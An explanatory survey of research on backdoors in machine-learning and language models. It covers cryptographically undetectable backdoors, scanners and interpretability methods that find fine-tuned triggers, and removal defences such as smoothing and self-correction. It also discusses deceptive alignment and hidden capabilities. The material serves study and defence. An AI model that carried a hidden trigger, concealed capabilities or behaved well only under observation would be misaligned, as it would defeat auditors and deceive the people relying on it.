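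This differs from the adversarial examples considered so far because the key holder changes every coordinate of the input and the output stays almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such collisions to create false matches or avoid true ones. The key could not turn a loan refusal into an approval. The harm is also harder to see in images, where changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 256 ought to leave the output nearly unchanged anyway. The key makes the match extremely close, and nobody else can efficiently produce one that close if standard lattice problems are hard. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

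Hiding the backdoor requires no cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that honest and backdoored models are statistically close, with a total variation distance of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. No auditor can have a larger advantage than this distance, even with unlimited time. Such an auditor could find a working z by searching every possible string, but this would not show that the model was backdoored. There are 2ⁿ strings, so honest matrices also have such keys by chance. Honest models therefore have the same weakness, but the attacker already knows a key to the backdoored one.

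The bound is also weaker than the cryptographic standard because √(m/n) is not negligible. For a million inputs and m = 1,000, it is about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient auditor can nearly reach this bound by summing the squares of all the first-layer weights. In this example, an honest model's total averages a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000. Testing one model this way gives the auditor an advantage of just under 1%. If the auditor could average the totals of 10,000 models from the same company, each with its own backdoor, the shift would be more than two standard deviations of that average.

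To test the idea, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, placing similar items close together. A simple classifier using these numbers reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But the first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, which guarantees very little. They leave the actual distance at these sizes to future work.

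Bogdanov and colleagues also searched for collisions in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted key gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that any of three search methods found. Keys this strong fall outside the statistical guarantee, although the researchers think it plausible that only inefficient tests could detect them.

Two papers from May 2026 study backdoors in more practical image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational undetectability to pretrained classifiers under a hardness assumption. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor for modern classifiers and reports that it withstands several defences. *AI Models Can Provably Hide Arbitrary Capabilities*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprinted in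 *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models*, extends the concern to whole capabilities that evaluators provably cannot draw out without a secret trigger. This is a different guarantee from hiding that the capability exists.

### Backdoors that auditors do find

Auditors have had considerable success detecting backdoors that researchers planted in language models by ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the unwanted behaviour). A trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the prompt, activates these backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about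 a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The scanner extracts poisoned training examples that a model has memorised, so its success depends on how the backdoor was inserted. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) retested it on 18 models whose training had biased them on whole tasks, without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content. It also failed to extract the triggers of two other models, even though those triggers worked every time.

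In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ, since the clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. One of their suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user praises Harry Potter, and the method should rank prompts about Harry Potter near the top.

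The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten from 0 to 1 for relevance to the backdoor. Scores across eight planted backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. This gives an auditor good leads, but someone still has to read the prompts and decide what they mean. The prompt collection included a few groups that the researchers had specified because those groups were close to the triggers.

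The method benefits from the fact that fine-tuning a model to react to one kind of prompt also changes how it processes related prompts, so an auditor can get close to the trigger without knowing it. The signature backdoor doesn't change the outputs for related inputs in this way. If an input's signature has one wrong bit, the output is almost certainly the same as it would have been from the model without the backdoor.

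Other tests use information that the auditor in the theorems lacks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Removing these features did not always stop the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple probes of internal activity that recognise when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, ranking a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) likewise tests a detector on 20 triggered responses and 20 ordinary ones.

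These results don't conflict with the theorems, because none of the tested backdoors used cryptography to make the model look honestly trained. The detection rates apply to attackers who fine-tune a model in the usual way, so a client can't use them to estimate how likely a scanner is to catch someone who uses one of the constructions above.

Interpretability researchers have become less focused on explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One of its priorities is monitoring a model's internal activity as it runs, because newer models do more of their reasoning without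 writing it down. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. These monitors run on the inputs that people actually submit, including any backdoored ones, and the undetectability theorems do not rule out that they could recognise them.

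## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A client who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to neutralise any backdoor it has. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered verifying the training, adding noise to the inputs, and training the model further by gradient descent. Their persistence theorem shows that further training can leave a backdoor intact.

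### Verifying the training

In verified training, the trainer gives the client a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Checking the proof takes far less work than the training itself. To stop the random Fourier feature backdoor, the check must also cover the random numbers used in training.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that the random numbers used in training are drawn correctly. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version of this protocol, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others, and the result is the bitwise sum of all the strings. The result is random if at least one server is honest, as long as every server reveals its string.

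Producing the proof takes the trainer considerably more work than training the model. A more serious problem is that the client and the trainer must agree on an algorithm. A bank that hires Snoogle for its computers can specify one, but a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise wants Snoogle to choose. A proof that Snoogle followed its own algorithm does not show that the algorithm doesn't plant a backdoor. The 2022 paper leaves this case to future work.

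### Averaging over noisy inputs

A client who already has the model h can apply randomised smoothing when they use it. Instead of taking the output h(x), they average h over many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate.

Theorem 7.1 of the 2022 paper covers models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their smoothed outputs differ by at most e√2 · r/σ, or about 3.84r/σ. This holds for any such model, even one trained maliciously. The theorem also shows that smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error, provided that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the true function changes by at most L (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance.

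Suppose a model has 10,000 input coordinates and an average error of 0.05, and the true function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.001. Noise of 0.5 can add 2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.1 to the error, for a total of 0.15. But it also guarantees that the output changes by at most 1/4 when the input changes by at most about 0.03.

That distance is tiny. If the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, flipping one coordinate moves the input by 2. The key to the random Fourier feature backdoor is always longer than 2, and with 10,000 coordinates and c = 3, as in the earlier example, its length is about 9.3. Guaranteeing the same stability over a distance of 9.3 would take noise of about 143. The error bound would then be about 29, which is too large to guarantee anything about outputs between −1 and 1.

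These are worst-case bounds, and noise may do less harm in practice. The client can check by smoothing the model and then measuring its error on held-out examples. This is safe because the stability guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. By the paper's formula, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs of the model for each input, regardless of d.

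An attacker who knows σ can plan to make larger changes to the input, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor can be adapted to tolerate noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that averaging over an input's neighbours helps only if the model is right about most of them, and that a malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

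Their example is a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a company with a secret list of favoured people. The company can make the model clear every filing that resembles a favoured person's. Smoothing would then give a stable but wrong answer for those filings. The accuracy test would not reveal this, because the filings close to a favoured person's occupy a minute share of a high-dimensional space. In 10,000 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Theorem 7.1 still holds, since it limits only the average error.

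### Self-correction

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose querying the model far from the input in question. They borrow Zamir's comparison to hand washing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The technique comes from 1980s work on correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo n, but is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u's cancel. All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so repeating the procedure with fresh values of u and taking a majority vote converges on the right answer without identifying which inputs the program gets wrong. After 101 repetitions, the chance that the right answer lacks a majority is about 1%.

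An attacker would place the errors deliberately, perhaps on every sum that involves a particular x, and then the call for x + u would always fail. A defence against backdoors therefore needs each query, taken alone, to look like an ordinary random input, whichever input the client cares about. If the model is right about nearly all ordinary inputs, it will be right about most of these queries.

### What it means to remove a backdoor

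Many models can be accurate enough to pass a client's test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among these models, which covers secret lists as well as secret keys. Their definition of security requires the defence to undo that choice.

A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw fresh labelled examples. For each data distribution, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models, such as those that honest training would produce. The mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model with error at most ε₀, its output has error at most ε₁ and closely matches what a clean model would give. In the strongest version, the output's distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of the clean one, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not tell which suspect model the mitigator started from.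 A weaker version for numerical predictions requires each prediction to be within δ of the clean model's, except with negligible probability.

A clean model can still be wrong about a particular tax filing, but the attacker did not choose the mistake. The client can check the suspect model's error on held-out data, so security depends on only one assumption, that the true labels are close to some simple kind of function. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since a client with enough labelled data could train one.

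### Three kinds of ground truth

The first result concerns functions of n inputs, each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in absolute value. The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the large weights in the suspect model's sum, which requires only querying the model.

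Suppose the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the labels are within the same mean squared distance of a heavy function. Then the model's weights are all within τ/3 of the function's corresponding weights. A weight that should be at least τ is at least 2τ/3 in the model, and one that should be zero is at most τ/3. A cut-off between τ/3 and 2τ/3 therefore recovers the correct list of parities, whatever the attacker did. The mitigator then estimates the weights from the client's own data, without using the suspect model.

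For decision trees of depth log n, this takes polynomial time, while a standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) time. But the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. Here τ is 2/n, and the model may be wrong on at most 1/(36n²) of inputs. For n = 100, that is one input in 360,000, and to be confident of it, the client would need to test the model on about a million examples and find no errors.

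For linear functions, the mitigator corrects one prediction at a time. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over an n-dimensional convex region. To predict the value at x\*, it draws a random point x, then a second point x′ on the line from x\* through x, chosen so that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region. It queries the model at both points and extends a straight line through the two values back to x\* to get an estimate. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates.

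This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. The bounds in the proof imply that 6,400 queries bring the chance of failure below one in 5,000.

The method's weakness is that it amplifies the suspect model's errors. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge, so x and x′ tend to be far from x\* and close to each other. A small error in the value at either point can therefore tilt the line enough to cause a large error at x\*. To guarantee a prediction within δ in n dimensions, the suspect model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. In 100 dimensions, guaranteeing a prediction within 0.1 requires accuracy to within 0.00005 on those inputs.

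A second version, for labels with symmetric random noise, uses about √n · ln n labelled examples. It lowers the growth in error to n^0.9 for large enough n, and prevents the attacker from biasing the average prediction. This result is purely asymptotic, because the proof's bound on the chance of failure stays above 100% until the client has more than 10¹⁷ examples. The method may work much better than the proof guarantees.

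For polynomials of degree k, the mitigator queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial to the values. The number of examples needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, while this method again needs none. But errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nk²)^k, which is about four billion for a quadratic in n = 100 dimensions.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defence must recover the true value at every input. For even k, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(k/2) equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball, but in high dimensions it is close to zero almost everywhere else. A suspect model that always returns zero is therefore accurate on nearly every input, whether the true function is this polynomial or zero everywhere.

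### Why no cheap defence works for all data

All of these methods rely on strong assumptions about the data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defence that can only query the model needs such assumptions to be more efficient than retraining.

Suppose a mitigator worked for every data distribution, and the suspect model had no backdoor and was always right. The mitigator would then be learning the true function by requesting labels for inputs it chooses. A 2009 theorem by Feldman shows that choosing inputs gives no real advantage to a learner that must handle every distribution. Such a learner can instead collect a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and look up the answer to each query there. A universal mitigator would therefore give the client essentially no advantage over training a new model. The proof does not cover defences that read the weights.

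### Catching the trigger as it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider a defender who can read the model and see the suspicious input. They define defence as a game over a fixed class of functions, such as all decision trees up to some size.

The attacker knows the defender's method and starts by choosing a data distribution and an original function f from the class. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class, which must differ from f at x\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. Finally, a coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to say which pair it received, and would be right half the time by guessing.

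The defender can succeed only because the trigger is random and the attacker commits to f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already behaved oddly at x\* and create f\* by moving the odd behavior elsewhere, so the two cases could look identical.

With unlimited computing, the defender's chance of losing depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest chance of losing the defender can achieve is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of one half. Linear classifiers with 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001. If the attacker can alter one input in a million, the best defence loses 0.1% of the time, up to a constant factor, but if the attacker can alter one in a hundred, there may be no defence better than guessing.

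The defender can win by learning a replacement from the suspect function itself. They use the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that there is at least an 80% chance the backdoor changed none of the labels. They then learn a function from these examples, use it to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeat with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's label, the defender flags the input.

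The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but any efficient learner can replace it. Every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples, whatever their distribution, is therefore efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. One example is a suitable class of random functions in which every two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The defender wins by default because the attacker cannot make a small change to a function and stay within the class.

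Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning, at least when inputs are uniformly random. A leaf at depth k receives 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million inputs reach depth 30 or more. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in f and depth k\* in f\*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as the trigger. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k\*) of the total. If the attacker may alter only 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, k + k\* must be at least 60. Since k is almost certainly below 30, k\* must be above 30. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

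### Where obfuscation blocks the defender

For general circuits of polynomial size, a defender with unlimited time almost always wins if the attacker can alter only a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs. But an efficient defender can do no better than guess, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. It uses a secret key to return one bit for each input, and the bits look random to anyone without the key. The attacker can "puncture" the key so that it works everywhere except at x\*. The attacker then makes f\* by obfuscating a program that contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for x\*. If the program contained the right bit, it would behave exactly like f, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The punctured key gives no clue to which bit is right, so an efficient defender cannot tell that f\*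 contains the wrong one.

This shows that no efficient method protects every circuit, but ordinary trained networks may still be defendable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth can be defended efficiently.

They are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it appears to be in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment. Relearning the model might also reproduce the problem, since learning caused it. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the leaf-depth test does. A developer would also have the training records, which could help, just as the original key in the obfuscation proof would make the trigger easy to spot.

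### How the two models differ

The two 2024 papers make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker.

| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data distribution | Nature | The attacker |
| Source of the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
| Defender's view of the model | Outputs only | Full description |
| Correctly labelled data | Available; some methods use it | None; the suspect model supplies the labels |
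| True labels | May be noisy | Match a function in the class exactly |
| Defender's task | Give an answer close to a clean model's | Say whether this input is the trigger |

Neither paper offers the bank a proven defence. Snoogle's customers submit inputs that Snoogle has prepared, and the game's guarantees do not cover such inputs. Self-correction allows for inputs chosen by the attacker, but its guarantees would hold only if loan decisions followed one of the simple rules above and applications were uniformly distributed.

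### Removal methods for language models

Newer methods for language models have experimental support instead of proofs. Antipov (2026) described three of them in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a November article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

The first deals with models fine-tuned by adding a small set of extra parameters. It looks for the directions in those parameters that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them without retraining. In experiments, this cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to below 10%, and the models kept most of what they had learned from fine-tuning.

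The second method works during training. It steers any malicious behaviour into a separate block of the model, which the developer switches off before use. The researchers tested it on four families of models, with three types of attack and two types of task. In most tests, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. Because the defender has to control the training, this method protects against poisoned data but not against a dishonest trainer.

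The third method is closest to the bank's situation, since it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender plants several backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for internal components that all of them affect. They suppress those components in the suspect model, then fine-tune it briefly to restore its quality. Antipov reports that the method worked on attacks that altered answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code, but gives no success rates. The method relies on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones, and an attacker who knew this could try to avoid them.

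A remaining success rate of 10% may also be too high if an attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Researchers can measure these rates only because they know the triggers. A client who suspects an undetectable backdoor has no trigger to test, so they cannot measure whether the removal worked.
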